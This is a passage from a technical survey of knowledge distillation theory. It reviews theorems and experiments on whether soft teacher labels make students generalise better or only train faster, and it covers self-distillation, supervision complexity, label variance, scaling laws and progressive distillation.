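The loss ½(ab − 1)² illustrates the last two conditions. Balance restricts the starting point to the lines a = b and a = −b. On a = −b, gradient descent converges to the saddle at the origin, but the last condition excludes this line because the loss there is above ½, its value at the saddle. On a = b, every small non-zero starting point satisfies the last condition and leads to a minimum.

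This result does not require the loss to be convex in the weights, but it does require a single best linear function for the student to find. Phuong and Lampert suggest that non-linear students may behave similarly, and leave that for future work. However, exact recovery does not extend to all non-linear students, since some students in Safran and Shamir's experiments got stuck at spurious minima.

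### Self-distillation as stronger regularisation

In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher and trains on the teacher's predictions, so it is hard to see why the student should improve. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explains this for kernel regression, where the model has fixed features and the best fit has a formula. In each round, the learner finds the smoothest function whose mean squared error on the current labels is at most some tolerance. That function's predictions become the labels for the next round.

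The labels split into components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. One round of fitting multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ by

λ/(λ + c),

where c > 0 depends on the tolerance. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1, and c stays at 0.1. The first fit keeps 91% of the component with eigenvalue 1 and 50% of the other. After two rounds of self-distillation, 75% and 12.5% remain. Mobahi and colleagues proved that the components with small eigenvalues shrink faster in general, even though c changes from round to round, for as long as the solution is guaranteed not to collapse.

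This improves predictions if the small-eigenvalue components are mostly noise. If they contain much of the target, self-distillation removes useful signal. Too many rounds do harm in either case, because the labels keep shrinking until the zero function fits them within the tolerance. In an example with 11 noisy points on a sine curve, the solution collapsed after four fits.

The theorem therefore shows that self-distillation changes the regularisation, but it does not show that the predictions improve. Mobahi and colleagues also proved that, for any number of rounds, a single ridge regression on the original labels with a suitably altered kernel gives exactly the same function. In this setting, anyone who knew the right kernel could skip the distillation.

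Their analysis does not depend on how the learner finds the best function in each round, so there is no optimisation error to bound. The analysis applies to neural networks only in the kernel regime, but they also tested ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of images in 100 classes. Test accuracy rose at first and fell in later rounds, as the theory suggests.

They also checked whether stopping training early would have the same effect. For each round, they trained new networks on the original labels until these reached the self-distilled network's training loss. The test accuracies differed, which also agrees with the theory, in which repeated fitting concentrates the solution on a few components but allowing a larger error in a single fit does not.

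### Labels that suit the student's kernel

A teacher with a different architecture can also produce labels that are easier for the student's kernel to fit. Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, measured this by

S = YᵀK⁻¹Y,

where Y is the vector of training targets and K is the student's kernel matrix.

Suppose two inputs are similar, so that K is 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. If both targets are 1, S is about 1.05. If the targets are 1 and −1, S is 20, because the student has to give opposite answers to inputs that its features barely distinguish. Softening these targets to 0.5 and −0.5 reduces S to 5.

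For two classes, Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the student's error rate is at most the sum of

- the teacher's error rate
- the student's margin loss, which penalises training predictions that disagree with the teacher's class or are closer to zero than a chosen margin γ
- a complexity term, (2√S + 2)√(tr K)/(γn)
- a remainder that shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

With 10,000 examples, γ = 0.5 and every diagonal entry of K equal to 1, the complexity term falls from 0.44 to 0.17 when S falls from 100 to 10. So a teacher with few errors and simple outputs gives a better bound than complicated hard labels.

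Soft labels help much only if the teacher's outputs align with the directions in which the kernel has large eigenvalues. Softening the labels does little by itself. Halving all the targets halves √S, but the student's predictions also shrink, so the engineer has to halve γ to keep the same margin loss, and the main part of the complexity term stays the same. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which softens the teacher's probabilities, also improved the alignment in their experiments.

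They tested the idea on CIFAR-100 with a weak convolutional student and a residual teacher that was 72.0% accurate. The student reached 47.3% accuracy when trained on hard labels, 50.1% with distillation at temperature 1, and 59.9% with distillation at temperature 4. They then trained the student on predictions from successively later stages of the teacher's training, so that the targets started simple and became more complex. This raised accuracy to 66.1% at temperature 4.

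Soft labels also helped when the 100 classes were grouped into two. The same student improved from 71.5% to 73.6% with ordinary distillation and to 76.1% with the sequence of teachers. So information about which classes resemble each other can't be the only reason soft labels help.

The theorem assumes that the student solves a regularised kernel problem exactly. A network does this only approximately, and only if its kernel hardly changes, but in the experiments it did change. At the beginning of training, the final teacher's predictions were about as complex for the student's kernel as random labels, which would make the bound useless. They became simpler only after the student's features had started to adapt. Student accuracy was higher when the teacher's and student's final kernels were more similar, but had no clear relationship with how often the teacher and student agreed on the training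 images. A theorem for a fixed kernel can't explain why distillation changes the kernel in this way.

Like the argument from learning rates, the bound gives an upper limit on the distilled student's error but no lower limit on the error of a student trained on labels. It also starts from the teacher's error rate, so it cannot guarantee that a student does better than its teacher, though some students do.

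### Less variable labels

Menon and colleagues (2021) gave a statistical explanation that doesn't require a kernel. The population loss depends on the labels only through the true probability of each class for each input. A hard label is a random draw from those probabilities. If the teacher supplied the true probabilities instead, the training loss for any fixed student would have the same expected value but vary less.

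In the earlier example, the label 1 has a true probability of 0.7 and the student outputs 0.6. With natural logarithms, the expected loss is 0.63. Over 100 such examples with hard labels, the average loss typically differs from this value by about 0.02, but with soft labels of exactly 0.7 the loss is 0.63 on every example. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this follows from the law of total variance. The loss varies partly because the inputs differ and partly because the labels are random, and perfect soft labels remove the second source of variation.

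A real teacher only estimates the probabilities, and its errors do not average out. If it outputs 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7, the squared error is 0.04 however many examples the student sees. The average of m hard labels for similar inputs has an expected squared error of 0.21/m, which falls below 0.04 once m reaches six. A biased teacher may therefore help when there are few examples but hurt when there are many.

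*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes in its review of this work that the trade-off between bias and variance also explains why the most accurate teacher may not be the best one. A teacher that outputs 0.99 whenever the true probability is 0.7 always picks the more likely class, so no classifier can be more accurate on those inputs. But its soft labels overstate the probability and are almost the same as hard labels.

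*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Bayesian teachers average the predictions of many plausible weight settings, which tends to give better probabilities. In six pairs of teacher and student architectures, students of Bayesian teachers were 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points more accurate than students of ordinary teachers. However, an average of several networks may also recognise more features than one network, so better probabilities are not the only possible cause.

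Lower variance gives a tighter bound on estimation error. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) adapts a theorem by Menon and colleagues that bounds the gap between training loss and population loss in terms of the variance of the loss and a measure of how many different students the architecture allows. The bound holds for all these students at once, so it applies to whichever one gradient descent finds, but it does not cover optimisation error. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* says that the variance result did not explain why minimising the distillation loss should make the student more accurate.

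Phuong and Lampert had also argued, against Lopez-Paz and colleagues, that an explanation based on label noise can't account for distillation's success on problems without noise. Their objection applies here too, since the hard labels of a parity function, for example, have no variance that soft labels could remove.

### Bounds on the gap between training and test loss

*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* treats both training runs as random processes whose properties are given. The bounds, published in May 2026, concern the generalisation gap, which is the expected population loss minus the expected loss on the training data. For the student, the training data carry the teacher's labels. If the teacher's gap varies little enough from one run to another, then

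student's gap ≤ teacher's gap + σ√(2K),

where σ measures that variation and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two processes. K includes the difference between the teacher's labels and the true ones, as well as the difference between the two training procedures.

One way to justify a small σ is to assume that the teacher's training is stable, meaning that replacing one of its n examples changes the loss on any input by at most β. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, n is 10,000 and β is 1/n, then σ is 0.015. If K is also 50, the student's gap is at most 0.15 above the teacher's.

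But K may grow in proportion to n, because the teacher's label may differ from the true one on each additional example. If K is 0.1n, the added term is 0.67 for every n, so more data never reduce it. K is also infinite if the student's training can produce networks that the teacher's training never could. The theorem explicitly assumes that this doesn't happen, which is a strong assumption when the teacher is much larger than the student.

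A companion result shows that the student's gap is at least c times the teacher's gap, minus K/η, where c and η are constants from another condition on the teacher's gap. If the teacher generalises badly, the student can therefore generalise much better only if K is large, meaning that the student differs substantially from the teacher.

Neither inequality bounds the training loss. A student that gives every class the same probability on every input has the same logarithmic loss on all examples, so its gap is zero even though it has learned nothing. To guarantee low population loss, one would also have to prove that the student's training loss is small.

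### Gradient descent on data with several features per class

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proved that soft labels help a non-linear network with a non-convex loss. The proof assumes a two-layer convolutional network with a smoothed ReLU, trained by gradient descent from random weights. It also assumes that the data have a "multi-view" structure, in which any one of several features can identify a class.

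Suppose an image classifier can recognise a cat by its eyes or by its ears. Most images show both, but a share μ show only one. A network trained on hard labels tends to learn whichever feature its random initial weights favour. Once the network uses that feature to classify most training images correctly, the gradient is too small for it to learn the other. It memorises the remaining training images, so its training error is zero. It fails on new images that show only the feature it missed. These are about half of the single-feature images, so its test error is about μ/2.

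An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks that start from different random weights. If each network learns only one of the two features at random, the probability that seven networks all miss the same one is 1/64. The ensemble can therefore recognise nearly all the images.

A student trained on the ensemble's outputs can learn both features, such as a cat's eyes and ears. Suppose a car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes, and the ensemble gives that image a 10% probability of being a cat. A student that recognises cats only by their ears can't match this output, so reducing the loss pushes it to learn about eyes, which training on the hard label "car" would not do.

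The theorem gives the following test errors, with high probability. The last column sets μ to 10% as an example.

| Model | Guaranteed test error | For μ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Single network trained on hard labels | between 0.49μ and 0.51μ | 4.9% to 5.1% |
| Ensemble of such networks | at most 0.01μ | at most 0.1% |
| Student of the ensemble | at most 0.01μ | at most 0.1% |
| Student of one network (self-distillation) | at most 0.26μ | at most 2.6% |

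In self-distillation, the student learns one feature because of its own initial weights and can learn another from its teacher. With probability one half, the teacher has learned the same feature as the student, so the student misses the other one. Half of the single-feature images show only that missed feature, so the error is about μ/4, just below the guaranteed limit.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved both bounds that the comparison needs, a lower bound of 0.49μ on the error after training on hard labels and an upper bound on the error after training on soft labels. The student has the same architecture as each member of the ensemble and trains on the same images. To get these bounds, Allen-Zhu and Li restricted the data and the network enough to determine which features gradient descent learns. They did not prove that natural images have the structure they assumed or that deeper networks learn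 their features in the same way.

Their experiments suggest that something similar happens on real images. Ten residual networks trained on CIFAR-100 averaged 76.4% accuracy, and their ensemble reached 81.1%. A student distilled from the ensemble reached 79.0%, and self-distillation gave 78.1%. Training the sum of ten networks as a single model gave only 73.2%, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from its size.

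All these networks reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, so the benefit of soft labels did not come from getting training out of a bad local minimum. As in Phuong and Lampert's experiment with digits, many networks have low training loss, and the outcome depends on which one gradient descent finds. A proof that training reaches the lowest possible loss would not show which one that is.

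The structure of the data seems to be essential. When Allen-Zhu and Li used inputs drawn from Gaussians or mixtures of Gaussians, labelled by another network, ensembles were generally no better than single networks. This was true even when 10% of the labels were wrong, which is evidence against the idea that ensembles work mainly by averaging out noise.

They also compared networks with nine kernel models on CIFAR-10. Distilling an ensemble into a single model improved accuracy for only two of the nine kernel models, by less than 0.6 points. Self-distillation improved all six of the ordinary networks they tested, but it improved only three of the kernel models and made the other six worse. This makes it doubtful that the theorems for fixed kernels explain most of the benefit in practice. But the results don't contradict Mobahi and colleagues, because a kernel model that is already regularised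 enough gains nothing from more regularisation.

### What replaces a guarantee on training

Several of these proofs apply to a deep non-linear student only if one assumes that its training succeeds or that it stays close to a kernel model.

| Theorem | What it shows | In place of a guarantee on non-convex training |
|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Paz and colleagues | Distillation has a better error bound if α is large enough | Exact minimisers that attain three assumed rates |
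| Phuong and Lampert, linear | Student recovers a linear teacher from n ≥ d soft labels | Convex loss and a start from zero |
| Phuong and Lampert, deep linear | Same recovery with several layers | Linear function, small balanced initial weights, infinitely small steps |
| Mobahi and colleagues | Self-distillation strengthens regularisation | Exact solution of a kernel regression in every round |
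| Harutyunyan and colleagues | Simple, accurate teacher outputs give a better error bound | Exact solution of a regularised kernel problem |
| Menon and colleagues | Accurate soft labels make the training loss less variable | Nothing: the bound covers every student, including badly trained ones |
| *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* | Student's generalisation gap stays close to the teacher's if the two processes are similar | Training as a given random process, with no limit on the training loss |
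| Allen-Zhu and Li | Students trained on soft labels have lower test error | Direct analysis of gradient descent for a two-layer network on multi-view data |

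## Does distillation produce a better student or only a faster one?

According to several theorems on distillation, soft labels lower a student's error on new data. Some researchers think that soft labels mainly make the student easier to train. The two explanations predict different results when one student trains on soft labels and another on hard labels, using the same examples, until neither improves. The hard-label student will still have a higher error on new data if soft labels produce a better student, but it will catch up if they only speed up training.

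### The original speech experiment

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave both explanations in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that soft labels carry more information per example than hard labels and make the gradient vary less between examples, so a small network can often learn from much less data and with a much higher learning rate.

Their evidence included a speech recogniser with 85 million weights, a slightly outdated version of the one in Android voice search. It assigned each short frame of sound to one of 14,000 classes. They trained it on about 700 million examples, then trained the same architecture on only 3% of them.

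| Labels | Share of the data | Accuracy on training frames | Accuracy on test frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100% | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| Hard | 3% | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| Soft | 3% | 65.4% | 57.0% |

With 3% of the data, soft labels recovered 12.5 of the 14.4 points of test accuracy lost with hard labels. Faster training can't explain this gain, because the network trained on hard labels fitted its own examples better than the one trained on soft labels. Hinton and his co-authors had to stop training the hard-label network early because it overfitted and its test accuracy began to drop sharply, but they didn't need to do this with soft labels.

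However, the teacher had trained on all the data, so its soft labels carried information from the 97% of examples that the student never saw. Another experiment in the same paper removes this advantage by training the teacher and student on the same examples. Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks on the full dataset, and the networks' averaged predictions were 61.1% accurate. A single network distilled from the ten reached 60.8%, compared with 58.9% for a network trained on hard labels alone. This improvement took eleven training runs instead of one.

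### Students that fail to copy their teachers

The usual explanation for these gains is that the student copies the teacher's learned function. Stanton and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the student and teacher predict the same class, separately from how often the student is right. They trained students only on soft labels, so the true labels could not affect the result.

A student can copy a small network closely. In one experiment, LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, was trained on 200 images of digits and then used to label a much larger set of images. A student with the same architecture, trained on those labels, agreed with LeNet-5 on over 99% of test images and was no more accurate than its teacher.

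A residual network with 56 layers behaved differently on CIFAR-100. The student again had the teacher's architecture, so it could have matched the teacher perfectly, but they agreed on fewer than 80% of the test images. Adding up to 50,000 synthetic images raised the agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. A perfect copy can't be more accurate than the original, so self-distillation improves accuracy only when the student doesn't copy its teacher perfectly.

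When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and so more accurate than any single one, students that agreed with it more often also tended to be more accurate. But this did not always hold. In one experiment, Stanton and colleagues trained the teachers on half of the CIFAR-100 training images. Students distilled on that same half were more accurate than students distilled on the other half, yet agreed with their teachers less often.

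Low agreement could mean that the student has seen too few of the teacher's labels to determine the teacher's function. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of generating more training images, but the best raised test agreement with an ensemble of five networks to only 86%. Larger students made little difference, and the problem also appeared with another architecture, with ImageNet and with text.

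The other possibility is that training fails to make the student match even the labels it was given. To test this, Stanton and colleagues measured agreement on the training images. When they rotated, flipped and recoloured these images, agreement fell to about 60% in self-distillation.

Self-distillation also makes the optimisation error visible. Normally nobody knows the lowest loss a network could reach, but here the teacher's own weights reach it. Stanton and colleagues used this in a simplified experiment with a 20-layer network:

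- After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images. After 5,000 passes, far more than engineers normally use, it agreed on 83%.
- Replacing stochastic gradient descent with Adam, another common optimiser, lowered the agreement.
- Giving the student the same initial weights as the teacher had before its own training made no difference to the agreement on test images, which was 77% either way.
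- Starting the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights helped only above a threshold. With a 25% share of the teacher's weights, training still ended at a poor loss. With 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

In the last test, only the starting point changed. The architecture, data, labels and optimiser stayed the same, so the failure must come from optimisation. The student may have been stuck in a spurious minimum like those Safran and Shamir found in much smaller networks. But agreement was still rising by about two points between 1,000 and 5,000 passes, so the student may instead have been crossing a long, nearly flat region.

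These tests show that the distillation loss is hard to minimise, but not whether it is easier or harder to minimise than the loss on hard labels. A student can also benefit from soft labels without coming close to the lowest distillation loss.

### Larger teachers can produce worse students

In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), Cho and Hariharan found that more accurate teachers produced less accurate students on ImageNet, which would not happen if students simply copied their teachers. Their student was an 18-layer residual network, which had an error of 30.24% when trained on hard labels alone. They combined hard and soft labels in the student's loss, either throughout training or only in the earlier part of it.

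| Layers in the teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error, soft labels throughout | Student's error, soft labels dropped partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| 34 | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| 50 | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

Cho and Hariharan attribute the pattern to a mismatch in capacity, in which a small student can't represent what a large teacher has learned. On CIFAR-10, one small student's predictions differed from its teacher's on 4.05% of test images when the teacher was three times as wide, and on 4.81% when it was eight times as wide. Distilling first into a medium-sized network and then into the small one did not help.

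Capacity can't be the whole explanation. An 18-layer student can represent an 18-layer teacher exactly, but it still did slightly worse when trained on soft labels throughout than when trained on hard labels. The differences between teachers are also only a few tenths of a point, and the ImageNet results include no measure of variation between runs.

Early in training, the student with soft labels was ahead of the one trained on hard labels alone, but it fell behind towards the end. Cho and Hariharan suggest that a small network cannot fit both kinds of label well, so late in training it fits the soft labels at the expense of the hard ones. When they dropped the soft labels partway through training, all three students finished more than 0.8 points ahead of the one trained on hard labels alone. For these students, at this length of training, the head start from soft labels produced a better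 final network.

Stopping the teacher's training early also helped, apparently because the less accurate teacher was easier to imitate. Training a 50-layer teacher for only 35 passes reduced the student's error from 29.35% to 29.05%.

### With enough text, hard labels catch up

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison using language models. A language model predicts the next token of a text, so the hard label is the token that actually follows and the soft label is the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens. The models had 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. All the text came from C4, a collection of English web pages, and teachers and students trained on different parts of it.

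"Distillation Scaling Laws" fits a formula that predicts a distilled student's loss on new text to within about 1%. The loss depends on the student's size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's own loss. The teacher's size matters only through its loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time can be as useful as a larger one trained briefly.

As in Cho and Hariharan's experiments, improving the teacher beyond some point makes the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues found that this point depends on how well the teacher and student can each learn from data, not just on their size. That ability includes how well training can optimise them.

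Distilled students had a lower loss than students of the same size trained on hard labels when the number of tokens was modest, but hard labels did at least as well given enough tokens or computation. Larger students needed more tokens or computation before hard labels caught up. Busbridge and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data, only the size of the network limits training on hard labels. A distilled student can match that result only if its teacher has exactly the right loss.

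The cost of the teacher also matters. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to process a token, and three times as many to train on it. Take a student with 1 billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens, and a teacher with 3 billion weights, trained on 60 billion:

- Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.
- Producing the teacher's soft labels takes another 1.2 × 10²⁰.
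- Training the teacher takes 1.08 × 10²¹.

The total is 11 times the computation needed to train the student alone. With the same computation, an engineer could train the student on hard labels for 220 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. Busbridge and colleagues found that when the total includes the teacher's training, hard labels always give the better student. Distillation is worthwhile if engineers already have the teacher or will also use it for something else.

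These results favour the idea that distillation mainly saves time. They leave open why it does so.

### The same solution with less noise

Xie and colleagues give one explanation, based on their theorem that hard and soft labels lead to the same student in logistic regression and related models. The proof is short. Write x for the teacher's input features, v for the ones that the student uses, and h for the function that turns a weighted sum into a prediction. With weights γ, the gradient on one example is

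(h(v·γ) − label) v.

At the best weights the average gradient is zero, so the average of h(v·γ)v equals the average of the label times v. If the teacher is perfect, its soft label for each x is the average hard label for that x. Because v is part of x, replacing the hard labels with these averages doesn't change the average of the label times v. Both kinds of label therefore give the same equation for γ, which has only one solution by strict convexity.

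The gradients on single examples still differ. At the best weights, their noise with hard labels equals the noise with soft labels plus a term for the variance of the label:

C_hard = C_soft + E[Var(y|x) vvᵀ].

C_soft comes from the student's misfit, the difference between the teacher's prediction and the best prediction the student can make from its own features.

Suppose v and u are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is

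y = 2v + 0.5u + noise,

where the noise has variance 1. The teacher sees both features and outputs 2v + 0.5u. The student sees only v, so its best weight is 2 and its squared misfit is 0.5² = 0.25. At that weight, the squared gradient averages 1.25 with hard labels and 0.25 with soft ones, so soft labels reduce the gradient noise fivefold.

Xie and colleagues average the weights over all the steps of stochastic gradient descent. In the long run, the variance of this average is the gradient noise divided by the number of steps, because v² is always 1 here. After 10,000 steps, the student's weight is typically off by 0.011 with hard labels and by 0.005 with soft ones. The student needs 50,000 steps to get within 0.005 with hard labels.

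How much soft labels help depends on both the label variance and the student's misfit. If the label variance were 0.01 instead of 1, soft labels would reduce the noise by only 4%. If the student also had access to u, its misfit would be zero, and soft labels would remove all the gradient noise at the best weights.

A companion theorem covers repeated training on a fixed dataset. Both kinds of label again lead to the same weights, provided the teacher has fully minimised its training loss on the same examples. Given enough examples, soft labels also reduce the gradient noise with high probability.

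### A non-convex case without label noise

Xie and colleagues also analysed a non-convex problem, in which the student approximates an n × n matrix M by a single vector x. Its loss is

¼‖xxᵀ − M‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the entries of xxᵀ and M, divided by four. M is symmetric and has eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ ≥ 0. The best x points along the eigenvector of λ₁ and has length √λ₁. The teacher is an approximation to M that keeps the r largest eigenvalues and sets the others to zero. In distillation, this simplified matrix replaces M as the target.

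Both targets have the same best solutions, x and −x. The gradient is also zero at other points, but these are all strict saddles, so gradient descent from a random start avoids them with probability one.

The labels contain no noise here, and each step uses the exact gradient. Any gain in speed must come from the simpler target. Each step multiplies the part of x along eigenvector i by

1 − η(‖x‖² − λᵢ).

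Suppose λ₁ = 1 and η = 0.1, and x already has length close to 1. If an unwanted direction has eigenvalue 0.65, each step multiplies the component of x in that direction by 0.965, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 129 steps. If the teacher has set the eigenvalue to zero, the factor is 0.9 and the same reduction takes 44 steps.

Distillation doesn't speed up convergence in the directions the teacher keeps. If the teacher keeps the direction with λ₂ = 0.8, that direction takes 228 steps with either target. Distillation therefore can't improve the final rate of convergence unless the teacher keeps only λ₁. Xie and colleagues proved that, with constant probability over the random start, distillation reaches a given accuracy at least as fast as direct training when the teacher removes enough directions to matter. For a tolerance ε, the matrix dimension has to grow as ε^(−c), where c depends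 on the eigenvalues. If c is 2, a tolerance ten times smaller needs a dimension a hundred times larger.

### Tests on images and text

In logistic regression experiments on artificial data, Xie and colleagues found that distillation needed fewer training steps even at the learning rate that worked best for hard labels. Lower noise also allowed a higher learning rate. For three of the four student sizes, the best initial learning rate was 0.1 with hard labels and 1.0 with soft labels, which is consistent with Hinton and colleagues' remark about higher learning rates.

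Another experiment used logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The teacher used all the principal components of the images (weighted sums of pixels that capture most of the variation), while the students used 100, 300 or 500. Distilled students approached the best weights in fewer steps at every size. The experiment measured distance from the best weights, not accuracy on new images.

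For language models, nobody can observe the variance of the next token directly, so Xie and colleagues used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. They trained a GPT-2 Medium model to estimate the entropy of texts in C4 and divided the texts into 13 groups, from the most to the least predictable. On each group they trained a GPT-2 Medium teacher, a GPT-2 Small student on the teacher's soft labels, and another GPT-2 Small on hard labels. They tuned the learning rate for training on hard labels and used the same rate for distillation.

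Distilled students reached the same loss on new text in fewer steps in all 13 groups, and the reduction was largest on the least predictable texts. This is what the theory predicts if entropy tracks label variance. But unpredictable texts may differ in other ways, such as vocabulary or subject. The number of steps also excludes the compute used to train and run the teacher.

Each student trained on only 2.48 billion tokens. The distilled students reached the final loss of the students trained on hard labels before training ended, so they were better as well as faster at this number of tokens. The experiment was too short to show whether the students trained on hard labels would have caught up.

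### When a faster student is also a better one

Xie and colleagues conclude that distillation helps "in optimization speed, not in generalization". This follows from the theorems for their models, but only when training never stops. An engineer who stops training after a fixed number of steps gets a better student from the faster method.

In the worked example, with one feature and 10,000 steps, gradient noise adds only about 0.0001 to a squared error of 1.25 when the labels are hard. If the student has 1,000 similar features, the same formula gives an increase of about 0.125 with hard labels and 0.025 with soft ones. The difference of 0.1 is 8% of the 1.25 that no student with these features can avoid.

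Speed and generalisation are especially hard to separate when each training example is new, because a student that needs fewer steps then also needs fewer examples. Many language models are trained roughly this way. In Busbridge and colleagues' runs with about 20 tokens per weight, only the largest models were trained on any text more than once.

With limited data that the student sees many times, training on the teacher's labels can lead to different weights than training on the original labels. Xie and colleagues' proof for a fixed dataset requires a teacher that has fully fitted the student's training examples. The speech teacher in the 3% experiment had trained on other examples too, so its labels could lead the student to different weights. The regularised teachers that Mobahi and colleagues studied don't fit their labels exactly, so their students can also end up with different weights.

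The proof also requires a single best student, but a large network can usually fit its training data in many ways. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, networks trained on hard labels were less accurate on test images than a student distilled from an ensemble. The hard-label networks had not simply run out of training time, since they had fitted almost all the training images.

In Xie and colleagues' non-convex example, soft and hard labels can't lead to different solutions, because the only minima, x and −x, give the same matrix. They acknowledge that their two settings are relatively benign and suggest studying losses on which gradient descent can stop at worse solutions. Stanton and colleagues' 20-layer students were trained on such a loss, and their final solutions depended on their starting points. If soft and hard labels lead a network to different solutions, training longer on hard labels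 may not remove the difference.

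## Can a teacher make a hard function learnable?

Some student networks reach higher accuracy when trained with a teacher than when trained on labels alone. In these cases the network can represent the better function, but training on labels did not find it.

### Shallow students of deep teachers

Ba and Caruana demonstrated this in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014) on TIMIT, a set of speech recordings in which the task is to recognise phones, the individual sounds of speech. Their teacher was an ensemble of nine deep convolutional networks. The students had one hidden layer of ReLUs and trained on the same 1.1 million inputs as the teacher, with the teacher's outputs in place of the labels.

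The students learned to match the teacher's logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. If the logits for three classes are 10, 20 and 30, the probabilities are about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995. The first two classes would have little effect on a student trained to match these probabilities. The logits preserve the teacher's ranking of the unlikely classes, with differences large enough to affect the loss.

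| Network | Trained on | Weights | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 neurons | Labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 neurons | Teacher's logits | 12 million | 21.6% |
| Three hidden layers | Labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 neurons | Labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 neurons | Teacher's logits | 180 million | 20.0% |
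| Deep convolutional network | Labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Ensemble of nine (the teacher) | Labels | 125 million | 18.5% |

A shallow network trained on the teacher's logits did as well as a three-layer network of the same size. Even a shallow network 15 times larger did worse than both when it was trained on labels. Ba and Caruana concluded that shallow networks are limited mainly by training methods rather than by what they can represent. They argued that a better algorithm should be able to train accurate shallow networks directly on the original data, since the students used no inputs beyond the original training set.

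Shallow networks trained on labels began to overfit before they learned an accurate function, while the students hardly overfitted. The teacher may therefore have reduced the estimation error more than the optimisation error. The result does not show that gradient descent got stuck at a high training loss.

No student matched the ensemble. Ba and Caruana attribute this to a lack of unlabelled data, because a teacher's outputs are least reliable on inputs it has overfitted. For CIFAR-10 they could add a million unlabelled images to the 50,000 training images. A student with one convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, then had an error of 14.2%. The error was 21.8% for the same architecture trained on labels and 11.0% for the teacher ensemble. But the student was trained on 21 times as many images as the network trained on labels, so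 comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's outputs.

The CIFAR-10 student was also about 30 times larger than a single deep teacher. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with students of up to 31.6 million weights, a more accurate teacher (93.8%) and an automated search for the best training settings. Their best student without convolution reached only 74.3%. One convolutional layer raised this to 87.7%, and four raised it to 92.6%.

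Distillation still helped at every convolutional depth Urban and colleagues compared, but it could not replace convolution. At 10 million weights, it improved the accuracy of networks with one convolutional layer from 84.6% to 87.3%, and of those with four from about 91.8% to 92.6%. The students without convolution may have failed because no values for 31.6 million weights compute an accurate function without it, or because such values exist and training did not find them. Urban and colleagues searched the training settings thoroughly to make the second explanation less likely, but they could not rule it out.

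### The signal in a half-trained teacher

These experiments do not show what the teacher's outputs contain that the labels lack. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives one answer for sparse parities. Networks can learn these functions from labels, but only after a long search for the relevant bits.

One example is the parity of six bits out of 100. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the label is y = x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆. There are about 1.19 billion ways to choose the six bits. Neither the labels nor a perfect teacher's outputs correlate with any single bit.

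A half-trained teacher still makes mistakes, and those mistakes can depend on the relevant bits. Suppose its output is

0.4 x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ + 0.1 (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆).

This output has a correlation of 0.1 with x₁ and zero with an irrelevant bit such as x₇. With 1,000 examples, the sampling noise in each correlation is about 0.015, so all six relevant bits are easy to distinguish from the others. A student can find them by computing 100 correlations instead of comparing 1.19 billion subsets. In the terms of Abbe and colleagues, the teacher's output has leap 1, while the parity has leap 6.

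In progressive distillation, the student trains first on one or more checkpoints (copies of the teacher saved during its training) and then on the finished teacher. Panigrahi and colleagues used a teacher with 50,000 hidden neurons and students with 100. Each training step used one fresh example. The teacher's accuracy began to rise after about 9.7 million steps and levelled off after about 10.8 million.

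They then trained students for a million steps on a single checkpoint before switching to the finished teacher. Students reached 100% accuracy when the checkpoint came from the middle of the rise, at step 10.2 million, but not when it came from the beginning or end. The teacher's correlation with the six relevant bits was strong during the rise and faded as training continued.

Panigrahi and colleagues set the teacher's temperature so low that its outputs were almost hard labels, so the softness of the labels can't explain this result. The student had to learn from the teacher's pattern of errors. Distillation can therefore help even when the true labels contain no noise. The same kind of signal may partly explain why Harutyunyan and colleagues got better students from a sequence of teachers than from the final teacher alone.

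### How many examples the student needs

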